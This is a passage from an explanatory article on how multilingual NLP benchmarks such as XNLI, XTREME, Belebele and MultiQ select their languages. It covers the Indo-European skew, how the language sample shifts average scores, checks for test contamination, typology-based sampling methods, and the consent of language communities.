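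Lauscher and colleagues trained models in English, then added 1,000 labelled examples in the test language. XLM-R gained an average of 34.7 points in parsing, which depends heavily on grammar, but only 2.5 points on XNLI. This fits their conclusion, based on correlations, that the amount of pretraining text matters more for understanding tasks and grammatical similarity matters more for tasks such as parsing. A thousand labelled pairs cost an estimated $10, but they cannot make up for a lack of pretraining text.

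## Does a benchmark with more languages have a fairer sample?

Since 2020, researchers have mostly responded to criticism of XNLI's language selection by building benchmarks with more languages. These benchmarks cover at least twice as many language families as XNLI and include regions it leaves out. But they still tend to add languages with plenty of text first, and about two fifths of their languages are still Indo-European.

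| Benchmark | Languages | Families, with isolates | Indo-European share | Macro-areas | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (2018) | 15 | 7 | 60% | 2 | People translated English items |
| XTREME (2020) | 40 | 14 | 40% | 3 | Nine existing data sets, some translated and some annotated in each language |
| XTREME-R (2021) | 50 | 16 | 44% | 5 | Ten data sets of the same two kinds |
| Belebele (2024) | 115, in 122 versions | 18 | about 39% | 5 | People translated English passages and questions |
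| MultiQ (2024) | 137 | 20 | 45% | at least 4 | Google Translate translated English questions |

None of the first four contains an Australian language.

### How XTREME and XTREME-R chose their languages

For XTREME, Hu and colleagues started from the hundred Wikipedias with the most articles in December 2019. This ruled out most of the world's languages but ensured that models such as mBERT had seen text in every candidate language. They first took every candidate that appeared in at least three of the nine data sets they were combining. This gave 19 languages, mostly Indo-European or major world languages. They then added 21 that appeared in at least one data set and came from less represented families, choosing two per family where they could.

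The first step is convenience sampling and the second is a rough form of stratification. The rule of two languages per family also addresses a weakness of XNLI, which has only one language from each family it covers outside Indo-European. XTREME includes both Swahili and Yoruba from Niger-Congo, and a model can perform very differently on the two. On Belebele, where random guessing scores 25%, XLM-R scores 62.8% in Swahili and 28.7% in Yoruba.

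XTREME-R covers more language families and regions than XTREME, but it also has a larger share of Indo-European languages, which were already overrepresented. Ruder and colleagues added ten languages. Haitian Creole and Cusco Quechua, which came with XCOPA, extended the benchmark to the Americas, and Wolof has a Wikipedia of only about 2,000 articles, far smaller than that of any language in XTREME. But six of the ten (Gujarati, Lithuanian, Polish, Punjabi, Romanian and Ukrainian) are Indo-European, so the family's share rose from 16 of 40 languages to 22 of 50, or 23 if Haitian Creole counts as Indo-European, as it does in Glottolog.

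The figure of 50 languages is also a total for the whole collection, and no single test covers them all. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* points out that only three of the ten tasks cover more than 15 languages: labelling parts of speech (37), recognising names (47) and matching sentences with their translations (38). The other seven, which include all the question answering and reasoning, cover between 7 and 15 each. A model's XNLI score in XTREME-R still comes from the 15 languages XNLI had in 2018.

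Some languages appear in many more XTREME-R tasks than others. English and Arabic each appear in nine, while Burmese, Gujarati, Haitian Creole, Javanese, Punjabi and Wolof each appear in one. Indo-European languages account for nearly half of all language-task pairs, and Niger-Congo languages for about 4%.

*On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* objects to dropping PAWS-X from XTREME-R because nobody had tested the task in most languages. It argues that a team should retire a task only when models do well in at least the languages they have seen in pretraining. In its own experiment on machine-translated test items, XLM-R's average fell from 89.5% over the original PAWS-X languages to 85.3% over 196 languages. For XNLI, the average fell from 80.5% to 72.4%. The true drops may be larger, because machine translations tend to keep English phrasing, which can make them easier for a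 model trained on English examples.

### Belebele, and one test with seven samples

Belebele, introduced in *The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024), tests reading comprehension with 488 short passages that professional translators had already put into some 200 languages for FLORES-200, a translation test. Annotators wrote 900 English questions about the passages, each with four possible answers. Translators then put the questions and answers into the other languages with the translated passage in front of them, and a second person checked each translation. This avoids the fault in XNLI, whose translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately. The passages come from English Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage pages, so their content has the same limits as that of the older translated tests.

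Bandarkar and colleagues count 27 language families, but they list the branches of Indo-European separately. Counting Indo-European as one family and including Basque gives eighteen. Their list also mislabels Tsonga, a Bantu language of southern Africa, as Afro-Asiatic. Seven languages appear in two scripts. Arabic fills seven of the 122 places, two for the standard language in Arabic and Latin script and five for regional varieties, while the whole Dravidian family has four. Guaraní and Haitian Creole are the only languages from the Americas, and Māori is the only one from the Pacific islands east of Indonesia and the Philippines.

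Belebele has the same questions in every language, so we can change the sample of languages and nothing else. The table averages two models' published per-language scores over the languages in each earlier benchmark. XLM-R was trained on English reading-comprehension questions, while GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, received only instructions.

| Languages in the average | Number | XLM-R | GPT-3.5 |
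|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 7 | 71.4 | 78.4 |
| MLQA | 7 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| XQuAD | 11 | 69.4 | 72.4 |
| XNLI | 15 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
| XTREME | 40 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| XTREME-R, without Quechua | 49 | 63.8 | 61.4 |
| All of Belebele | 122 | 54.0 | 50.6 |

The average score falls each time the list of languages grows. XLM-R's average on XNLI's fifteen languages is 14.5 points higher than its average on the full set, and GPT-3.5's is 21 points higher. Expanding the list to XTREME-R's languages removes only about a third of this gap for XLM-R and about half for GPT-3.5.

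Which model scores higher also depends on the sample of languages. GPT-3.5 leads on the languages of all four older benchmarks, by 3 to 7 points, but XLM-R leads on the three larger samples. GPT-3.5 does very well in languages with abundant text but scores close to chance in many others, including Tamil (32.8%) and Georgian (33.0%), where XLM-R exceeds 60%. A researcher who tested both models only on XNLI's languages would have recommended the wrong one for much of the world. Both models are old and their ranking no longer matters, but the sample could also change the ranking of any two models that divide their training text differently among languages.

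Belebele's average is still too high to represent the world's languages. XLM-R averages 61.7% on the 49 Indo-European versions, not counting the two creoles, and 48.8% on the other 73. Reducing the Indo-European share from 40% to 6.2%, the family's share of the world's languages, would lower the overall average by another 4.4 points. This estimate assumes that the languages in Belebele are typical of their groups, and it includes only languages for which FLORES-200 already had a translation. XLM-R also scores low in some Indo-European languages, with 33.8% in Tajik and 30.3% in Central Kurdish, about as low as in many African languages.

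### Why extra languages add less and less variety

In the survey by Ploeger and colleagues, feature coverage stopped rising much at about 40 languages, and probability partly explains why. If a fifth of languages have some feature value, a random sample of 15 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% have it, the chance is 26% with 15 languages, 55% with 40 and 94% with 137. Common values therefore appear early, leaving fewer for each further language to add.

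Benchmark makers also don't choose languages at random. They can add a language most easily when data for it already exist, and such languages are often close relatives of those already included. MKQA's grammatical distance is slightly below average partly because ten of its 25 languages fall into four clusters of close relatives, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Cantonese and Mandarin. Samples of ten or fewer languages vary widely in this distance, so a small, well-chosen sample can be more varied than a larger one chosen with less care.

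A benchmark can also cover most grammatical features while its average score is weighted heavily toward one language family. Holtermann, Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MULTIQ*, wrote or collected 200 simple English questions, such as how many feet a chicken has, and translated them into every other language that Google Translate offered in February 2024. The 137 languages cover at least 95.4% of the features in Grambank, but 45.3% of them are Indo-European. (The paper wrongly mentions Turkish as Indo-European, so the true share may be slightly lower.) A single language with a rare feature raises the coverage but contributes less than 1% of the average.

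In a benchmark as large as MultiQ, scores depend heavily on which languages are included. Mixtral, the best of the six open models tested, answered 87.7% of questions correctly in its ten best languages, 67.4% in its fifty best and 33.8% in all 137. Bad translations may explain some of that drop. Native speakers of 19 languages judged 91.6% of the translations correct on average, but only 60.0% in Tagalog. Holtermann and colleagues accept these errors in order to cover more languages.

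ChiKhaPo covers more than 2,700 languages, over a third of those in use today and far more than any other benchmark discussed here. It reaches that breadth by testing knowledge of words, but a model that can translate single words in a language may still fail to follow a passage in it. Even if the sample is fair for vocabulary, its scores may be a poor guide to the skills that XNLI and XQuAD measure.

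### What 51 benchmarks cover between them

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, an audit from October 2026, pooled 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 data sets. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, extracted the details from the papers, and people then checked them. The pool contains 219 languages, about 3% of the world's total, from 29 families. Indo-European languages make up 83 of the 219, or 38%, which is roughly their share in XTREME alone.

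Atlantic-Congo, the main part of what other catalogues call Niger-Congo, comes second with 39 languages. Almost all of them are in the pool because of Africa-only collections such as AfroBench and IrokoBench, so the pool is more diverse than the individual benchmarks in it. A developer who reports a general multilingual benchmark does not cover all 39 languages without also running the African benchmarks.

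| Region | Languages in the pool |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 |
| Europe | 45 |
| South Asia | 43 |
| Americas | 14 |
| Central Asia | 9 |
| Oceania | 2 |

Oceania has more than 1,400 living languages, and only two are in the pool. The audit describes the Oceanic branch of Austronesian as absent, but Belebele, one of its 51 benchmarks, contains Māori, which belongs to that branch. The figures for other regions partly reflect which benchmarks the researchers, who work in India, chose. Fifteen of the 51 cover only Indian languages, and without them South Asia would have fewer languages and much less weight.

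A language can be in the pool and still get little testing. The 48 languages with only one data set are 22% of the 219, but the researchers give the share as 36% or 37%, which would be about 80 languages. Either the count or the percentage is wrong, so the safest reading is that 22% to 37% of the languages have no second data set to confirm a result.

Languages with more text are usually tested on a wider range of skills, a second skew that a count of languages does not show. The ten best-resourced languages each have tests in a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task, while the 160 least-resourced typically have tests in one to three. For languages in Joshi and colleagues' lowest class, 29% of the entries concern translation and 25% sentiment or other classification. Coding, safety and following instructions account for about 1% each.

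Benchmarks that cover many languages usually do so through translation. If each language in each data set counts as one entry, 56% of entries are translated from English, 36% were written by people in the language and 8% are partly adapted. Only 35% of the data sets are translations and 53% are original, so the average translated data set covers about 2.3 times as many languages as the average original one. Teams that translate can reuse one set of English questions, while teams that write their own need speakers, topics and sources for each language. The least-resourced languages depend most on translation. Only about a fifth of their entries are original, compared with about two fifths for the best-resourced languages.

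Global-MMLU and INCLUDE, two collections of exam questions, take the two different approaches with almost the same number of languages. Global-MMLU has 42 language versions of a test first written in English, so, as with XNLI, its scores are comparable between languages but its subject matter comes from the English original. INCLUDE takes questions from local exams in 44 languages, so a question about law or history can concern the country where people speak the language, but its scores are harder to compare between languages. Adding more languages to either benchmark would not solve its problem.

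### Which tests developers report

The four older benchmarks have largely disappeared from the announcements of new models. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 with open weights and eight closed. The most cited multilingual tests, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appeared in only four releases, so XNLI, XQuAD, MLQA and PAWS-X can each appear in at most four. Eight releases reported no multilingual test. AfroBench and IrokoBench, which would have done the most to correct the skew, were almost never used.

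Newer benchmarks do not necessarily have a better sample of languages. Six of the eleven languages in MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, are Indo-European, the same number as in the original XQuAD. FLORES-200 covers far more languages, but it measures translation rather than understanding.

Readers often cannot check the sample because the languages tested are not listed. Eleven of the 15 open releases listed them, but only one of the eight closed releases did. Without the list, readers cannot tell whether a multilingual average covers seven European languages or seventy from around the world, and they cannot recalculate it by family.

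Researchers still use the older tests. A 2025 paper on adapting models between languages used XNLI and XQuAD, and anyone comparing a new method with earlier ones has a reason to do the same. Larger collections also include the older tests. XTREME contains all four, XTREME-R keeps XNLI, XQuAD and MLQA, and AfriXNLI reuses XNLI's items. Researchers may therefore report results on a 50-language benchmark and still rely on the 2018 and 2019 samples for most of their evidence about understanding.

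### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training text, is most likely for tests that have been public for years. The developers of BLOOMZ and Aya-101 deliberately used PAWS-X to train their models to follow instructions, so *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* left it out of its tests of those models.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* brings together several earlier studies that looked for signs of contamination in ten open models, most from 2023 and 2024. The studies flagged nine of the ten models on PAWS-X, nine on XQuAD and seven on XNLI. None of the studies tested MLQA.

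The audit then applied two methods to seven open models released between July 2024 and February 2026. STAMP compares a model's results on the original items with its results on nine paraphrases of each, since a model that has memorised an item should do better on the exact wording. The Data Contamination Quiz asks a model to pick out an original item from among altered copies, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

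| Test | Combinations of model and language flagged by STAMP | Originals recognised in the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (2019) | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (2022) | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| Global-MMLU (2024) | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| INCLUDE (2024) | 1.0% | 18.8% |

STAMP flags a combination when the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so chance could account for flag rates of up to about 5%. The newer tests' rates of 1% and 1.7% are below that and show no sign of contamination. PAWS-X shows a strong sign of it, with 19 of 28 combinations flagged. This newer round did not include XNLI or XQuAD, so the evidence on them still comes from the earlier studies.

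The two methods sometimes give different results. STAMP flags Tiny Aya, a small model from 2026, in all four PAWS-X languages tested, but the model recognised only 11.4% of the originals in the quiz, fewer than expected from guessing. The quiz question also includes the data set's name, which can influence the answer. When the researchers gave the models the same 100 English mathematics problems under two different data set names, one model's recognition rate changed by 23 points.

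Both methods need a language model to write the paraphrases or altered copies, and such models write worse in languages with little text. Poor copies can make an original too hard or too easy to identify, regardless of what the tested model has seen. Recognition on the quiz is higher in English than in other languages, 47.6% against 30.1% for PAWS-X, but this could come from either more exposure to the English items or a weaker test in the other languages.

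Contamination can add to the skew in reported scores. If models have memorised test items, their scores rise in the languages that the old benchmarks cover, which for PAWS-X are all Eurasian, but not in languages added later. An earlier study cited in the audit found that models trained on a test in English also scored too high on translated versions. A new benchmark translated from an old English one may therefore contain questions that were already in models' training data, even if its 42 or 122 language versions are new.

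## How should the languages of a benchmark be chosen?

Benchmark makers have mostly added languages as data became available, so even large benchmarks keep much of the old skew. The alternative is to choose languages by a set rule and then collect the data. Ploeger and colleagues give the most detailed rule of this kind (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026). Their software takes a list of candidate languages and picks a sample of any size based on the languages' grammatical structure.

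They know of only two earlier works that chose languages this way. One dropped the language that linguists had described less fully from every pair that was too similar, so it favoured well-studied languages. The other clustered languages by twelve hand-coded features and took the most typical member of each cluster.

### Measuring the distance between two languages

The framework starts from the grammatical features in Grambank. Of the database's 195 questions, 189 are yes-or-no, and the other six, about word order, allow further answers. A numeral, for example, can come before the noun, after it, or in either place. Ploeger and colleagues split these six into yes-or-no features and report 209 features in total, although splitting each of the six in two would give 201. Each language becomes a row of ones and zeros, with gaps where the answer is unknown.

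The distance between two languages *A* and *B* uses only the *s* features that Grambank records for both:

*d*(*A*, *B*) = √( (209 / *s*) × Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² )

Since every *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* is 0 or 1, the sum is the number of features on which the languages differ. Suppose Grambank has values for 150 features in both languages, and they differ on 60. The distance is √(209/150 × 60), or 9.1. Without the factor 209/150 it would be 7.7, and poorly described languages would look closer to all the others because they have fewer features on which to differ. Scikit-learn's *nan_euclidean_distances* does the same calculation.

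Calculating distances only from recorded features improves on URIEL's method, which counts unknown features as zeros. It still assumes that two languages differ on the unrecorded features as often as on the recorded ones, which is a weak guess when few are recorded. Ploeger and colleagues therefore remove every language with more than 25% of its features missing. They also remove entries for whole groups of languages, such as Oceanic, and rescale the distances to run from 0 to 1.

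### MaxSum and MaxMin on five languages

Once the distances are known, the remaining step is to pick the languages that are furthest apart. "Furthest apart" can mean the largest total distance between all the languages in the sample (MaxSum) or the largest distance between the two most similar ones (MaxMin). Checking every possible sample takes too long; when Ploeger and colleagues tried it for MaxSum, the program did not finish. They instead use a shortcut that adds one language at a time, which the invented distances below illustrate.

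| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.0 | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | – | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 1.9 |

Both procedures begin with the language whose distances to all the others have the largest sum, which is A. Both then add the language furthest from A, which is B. They part ways at the third language:

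| Candidate | Distance from A | Distance from B | Sum (MaxSum) | Smaller distance (MaxMin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | **1.3** | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | **0.6** |
| E | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

MaxSum adds C because it has the largest summed distance to A and B. C is very unlike A but fairly similar to B, so the sample now has two languages from the same extreme. MaxMin adds D, whose nearest neighbour in the sample is 0.6 away. If the team wants a fourth language, MaxSum adds D and MaxMin adds C, so both end with the same four and leave out E, the most typical of the five.

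Ploeger and colleagues present MaxSum as a form of variety sampling, suited to a worst-case estimate, and MaxMin as a form of probability sampling, suited to an estimate of general performance. MaxMin is only loosely a form of probability sampling, because it involves no chance, starts from the same two extremes as MaxSum, and spreads the sample over the range of structures regardless of how many languages share them. The average score on such a sample is therefore not guaranteed to match the average over all languages.

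Samples of twenty languages chosen with MaxSum or MaxMin do better than other samples on measures of structural diversity. The average distance between pairs is 0.86 for MaxSum and 0.84 for MaxMin, compared with 0.72 for the twenty languages that researchers use most often when they claim typological diversity. This is expected because the procedures maximise these distances, and Ploeger and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check. The diversity measures level off at around twenty languages, the sample size that the researchers used to test the procedures on model scores.

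### Three tests with samples of twenty

In each test, Ploeger and colleagues took a task with results in many languages, used each method to choose twenty of the languages, and compared the sample's average with the average over the full set. The convenience sample consists of the twenty most-used languages. For methods that involve chance, they drew ten samples and averaged the results. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation across these samples.

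| Sample of twenty | Topic of Bible verses, XLM-R Large | Translation into English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 59.7 | 46.64 |
| Random languages | 12.4 ± 3.3 | 34.74 ± 3.3 |
| Random families | 8.6 ± 2.1 | 32.74 ± 1.2 |
| Random genera | 10.3 ± 3.1 | 33.00 ± 1.0 |
| MaxMin | 13.6 | 31.52 |
| MaxSum | 5.9 | 30.05 |
| **All languages** | **10.1** | **32.69** |

The convenience sample greatly overestimates performance on both tasks. On the verses, its average implies that XLM-R Large gets most answers right, but the model fails in nearly every language. The other five methods all come within five points of the full average, and the differences between them are much harder to interpret.

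The first task comes from *Taxi1500* (Ma, Imani and colleagues, 2023). They had crowd workers sort 1,077 English verses from the New Testament into six topics (recommendation, faith, description, sin, grace and violence) and copied the labels to the same verses in about 1,500 other languages. For example, a verse about James, the brother of John, being killed with a sword is labelled violence. The workers' agreement was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and Ma and colleagues concede that the topics are subjective. Models are trained on 860 English verses and tested on 111 verses in each language.

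The average of 10.1 is lower than the accuracy of guessing at random among the six topics (17%) or always answering "recommendation", the most common topic (26%). This is probably because the scores are not accuracies, although Ploeger and colleagues label them so. Ma and colleagues use macro F1, which averages a score for each of the six topics. Each topic's score combines how many of its verses the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that topic. Random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 16, and always answering "recommendation" gives about 7. MaxSum's 5.9 is what one would expect from a model that gives nearly every verse the same label.

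An average over all the languages mostly reflects how many of them the model has never seen. Only 73 of the languages were in the pretraining text of all four models that Ma and colleagues tested, and 1,149 were in none. The smaller XLM-R Base scored 52 in German and 66 in Persian, but 6 in Hixkaryana, a Cariban language of Brazil. It scored 49 after training on 860 labelled Hixkaryana verses, so the language was not too hard for it.

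Suppose XLM-R Large scores about 60 in a language from its pretraining data and 7 in any other. Each pretraining language in a sample of twenty then raises the average by two to three points. MaxMin's average is 3.5 points too high, about what slightly more than one extra pretraining language would produce. In effect, the task shows whether a sample has about the right number of languages with pretraining text, but is a poor guide to whether it covers the right structures. Ploeger and colleagues repeated the test using only the languages in each model's pretraining data, and the convenience sample still gave too high an average.

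Results are similar for the other three models, mBERT, XLM-R Base and Glot500-m (a version of XLM-R extended to about 500 languages). Across the four models, MaxMin missed the full average by 0 to 3.5 points, and sampling by genus, averaged over ten draws, missed it by 0 to 1.5 points. But a benchmark team draws only one sample, and a single draw by genus could easily miss by three points, so the two methods perform about equally well in practice.

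Scores on the second task are well above the floor. NLLB-200, Meta's model for translating between about 200 languages, translated sentences from FLORES-200 into English. BLEU measures how closely its output matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ploeger and colleagues used only languages in Latin script (89, according to their preprint) to keep the writing system from affecting the comparison. The result therefore doesn't cover Arabic, Hindi, Chinese or any other language written in a different script.

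On this task, random families came closest to the full average, missing it by 0.05 points, while MaxMin missed by 1.17. But a single draw by family is typically off by about a point too, so the two methods are again about equally accurate for a team that draws only once. Drawing languages at random should give the right result on average, but the ten draws came out two points too high, so ten draws are too few to rank methods that differ by a point or two.

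The third task tests tokenizers, not language understanding. Ploeger and colleagues took 1,000 Bible verses in each of 571 languages, again only in Latin script, and counted how many tokens the tokenizers of mBERT, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Phi 4 split them into. More tokens mean slower processing and a higher bill for users who pay by the token. For all four tokenizers, the convenience sample gave a clearly lower count than the full set, and MaxMin came close to the full set's average and spread. An earlier version of the paper found the same with the tokenizers of XLM-R, GPT-2 and a multilingual E5 model.

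This is the most current of the three tests, since its models (Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Phi 4) are all from 2024, while those in the first task are from 2018 to 2023. But Ploeger and colleagues did not include random families or genera, so the test cannot show whether choosing languages by structure beats those simpler methods. Bible translations also differ in how much they explain, which affects the number of pieces regardless of the language.

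Together, the tests are strong evidence against choosing the most-used languages but weak evidence for any particular alternative. Choosing languages by structure still has two practical advantages. The same list of candidates always gives the same sample, so nobody can redraw it until the result looks good. MaxSum also gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which was below the full average on both scored tasks and for all four models on the verses.

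### Which language to add next

Ploeger and colleagues also used MaxSum to choose one language to add to an existing benchmark, given the languages already in it. The table shows the average entropy of the grammatical features, in bits, before and after the addition.

| Benchmark | Languages | Of which in the calculation | Suggested addition | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
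| XCOPA | 11 | 7 | Tariana | 0.599 | 0.667 |
| TyDi-QA | 11 | 7 | Movima | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Aya Evaluation Suite (human-annotated) | 7 | 5 | Yele | 0.571 | 0.660 |
| Universal Dependencies | 158 | 80 | Tariana | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| FLORES-200 | 195 | 105 | Tariana | 0.717 | 0.721 |

Tariana is an endangered Arawakan language from a remote area of north-western Brazil. One Tariana word can express what takes a sentence in other languages. People in the area marry speakers of other languages, so everyone is multilingual, but they strongly disapprove of mixing languages. Tariana has developed features that its close relatives lack. Movima, spoken in Bolivia, and Yele, spoken on an island of Papua New Guinea, have no proven relatives.

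Adding one language makes a real difference to a small benchmark such as XCOPA, which gains 0.068 bits, but almost none to a large one such as FLORES-200, which gains 0.004. The suggested additions are also based on incomplete lists, because the calculation could include only languages that Grambank describes well enough. It left out four of XCOPA's eleven languages and nearly half of those in FLORES-200, and including them might change which language is the best addition.

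A language can be ideal structurally and still be almost useless for comparing models. If no model was trained on any Tariana, all of them will probably guess, and a Tariana test set will show only that they are guessing. Ploeger and colleagues write that speakers' needs and the availability of data should count too, and they do not recommend adding Tariana to every benchmark. They say a team can account for both factors by shortening the list of candidate languages before running the selection procedure.

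They tried this on Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. Its website lists languages that people have offered to annotate but have not yet delivered data for. Seventeen of these were new to the collection and in Grambank. MaxSum picked Seri, an isolate of north-western Mexico, from these seventeen. Adding Seri raises the entropy from 0.681 to 0.685, two thirds of the gain from adding Tariana.

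The procedure can also use distances other than grammatical ones. Ploeger and colleagues gave MaxMin the distances in kilometres between the places where languages are spoken, and it selected twenty languages scattered around the globe. This avoids dividing the world into macro-areas, which counts all Eurasian languages as equally close and made XNLI's geography score depend on the area Arabic was assigned to. However, a single point on the map poorly represents where a language like English or Arabic is spoken.

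### Four aims, and what each would do to XNLI

Choosing languages by structure suits teams that want to know whether a method works across the range of human grammar. Teams with other aims need different lists of languages.

A team that wants each score to count as separate evidence should spread its languages evenly over families. Choosing one language per family is easy to explain and needs no database of language features, and sampling by family did well in the translation test. But it gives Basque as many places as all of Niger-Congo. A team could instead allocate places in proportion to the number of languages in each family, so that a benchmark of fifteen languages would include about three from Niger-Congo, three from Austronesian and one from Indo-European.

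A team that wants to know how well technology serves people should weight languages by their speakers. Blasi and colleagues give this aim a formula that also covers the alternatives. The utility *u* of a system in a language is its score divided by the best possible score. The demand for a language with *n* speakers is

*d* = *n*^τ / Σ *n*^τ

where the sum runs over all languages. The overall measure is the sum of *d* × *u*. If τ is 1, every speaker counts equally. If τ is 0, every language counts equally, and values in between are compromises.

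Suppose the world had three languages, with 100 million, 1 million and 10,000 speakers, and a system's utilities in them were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Weighting the languages by number of speakers gives an average utility of 0.90, because the largest language has 99% of the weight. Weighting them equally gives 0.60. With τ at 0.5, the weights are about 90%, 9% and 1%, and the average is 0.87.

The measure treats a system as useless in any language without test results. If languages count equally, a perfect score in all 15 XNLI languages would therefore give only 15/6,500, or 0.2%. This estimate is too low, since a model that handles Spanish well is unlikely to be useless in Portuguese, but it shows how much evidence is missing, which a plain average does not.

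Blasi and colleagues used the measure to ask where better technology would do the most good. Ranking by number of speakers puts Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish first. Balancing speakers and languages favours large but badly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba and Oromo, and giving languages still more weight brings up small ones such as Warlpiri and North Sámi. They were ranking languages for investment, but the same weights can guide the choice of test languages. Their results also show that a language may be too coarse a unit. In question answering, speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania got about 10% less utility than Swahili speakers in Kenya, a gap that a single Swahili test set would hide.

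The fourth aim is to follow what the speakers of a language want, which calls into question whether researchers should choose the languages at all. Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, writes that after generations of exploitation, Indigenous people often respond badly to the idea that their languages are "data ready for the taking". Under the United Nations declaration on their rights, Indigenous peoples may determine their own cultural development. Bird concludes that a community should drive any language project, with outsiders supporting plans it has already made. The work should begin with long conversations about what people want for their language, rather than with a finished project.

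Communities may want things for their languages that have little to do with models. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, Bird (2022) recounts how Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, told a government meeting on Indigenous languages in Australia that "we need to prioritise 'on land' over 'online'". A survey there found that most people cared less about becoming fluent than about a connection to their language and culture. Many communities use their own language for local knowledge and a national one for school, health care and jobs, so a test of whether a model can read government documents in the local language may measure something that nobody there needs. Bird therefore objects to placing all languages on one scale from low to high resources, and distinguishes standardised, local and contact languages.

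Taxi1500 shows that covering many languages can conflict with involving their speakers. It covers so many because Ma and colleagues ruled out any task that would have required hiring experts in the languages tested, but that decision also meant that no speakers had a say in whether or how researchers used their language.

Following communities' wishes also has drawbacks. Communities that welcome a benchmark probably differ from those that refuse, for instance in how much they already use their language online, so an average over the willing ones would not describe the rest. If nobody tests a language, its speakers have no independent evidence to check a company's claim to support it. Bird, who is not Indigenous and explicitly does not speak for Indigenous people, writes about how outsiders should work with communities but does not say what a fair benchmark would contain.

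The table shows how XNLI's fifteen languages might change under each aim. The swaps are only illustrations, since nobody has run the procedures on XNLI. The additions in the second row are MaxSum's suggestions for other benchmarks, and those in the fifth come from Blasi and colleagues' balanced ranking.

| Aim | Languages removed | Languages added | Indo-European languages | Families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
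| XNLI as it is | | | 9 | 7 |
| Cover structures | Urdu, Bulgarian, French | Tariana, Movima, Yele | 6 | 10 |
| Cover families evenly | All Indo-European ones except English | Indonesian, Telugu, Japanese, Korean, Finnish, Georgian, Quechua, Guaraní | 1 | 15 |
| Weight by speakers | Greek, Bulgarian, Thai | Bengali, Portuguese, Indonesian | 9 | 7 |
| Balance speakers and languages | German, French, Greek, Bulgarian | Amharic, Bengali, Oromo, Yoruba | 6 | 7 |
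| Follow communities | Depends on the communities | Depends on the communities | – | – |

Weighting by speakers leaves the Indo-European share at 60%. Someone who favours this approach should criticise XNLI for including Bulgarian and leaving out Bengali, but has little reason to object to its share of Indo-European languages. Covering families evenly removes Hindi and Spanish, which together have about a billion speakers. It also leaves open which of the hundreds of families to include. The eight languages added in the table all have a fair amount of text, so the availability of text still affects the choice.

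Choosing languages to cover linguistic structures would replace only three of XNLI's languages but would have a large effect on scores. Without adaptation, XLM-R Base averaged 38.5% on the ten languages of AmericasNLI, compared with 74.2% on XNLI. If it also scored 38.5% in Tariana, Movima and Yele, and these replaced three languages with average scores, its XNLI average would fall to about 67%. Community consent would matter most for these three languages. Bird's objections apply much less to XNLI's present languages, because they are standardised and have many readers and writers.

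The aims conflict less than the table suggests, because a team can apply them at different steps. It can first identify candidate languages by consent and the availability of translators, as Universal Dependencies did through offers to annotate, and then choose among them by structure or family. It need not consider the number of speakers, because readers who have the score for each language can later weight the average by speakers or by anything else. They can't do this for a language that was left out, so a general-purpose benchmark should choose its languages for coverage and publish the score for each one.
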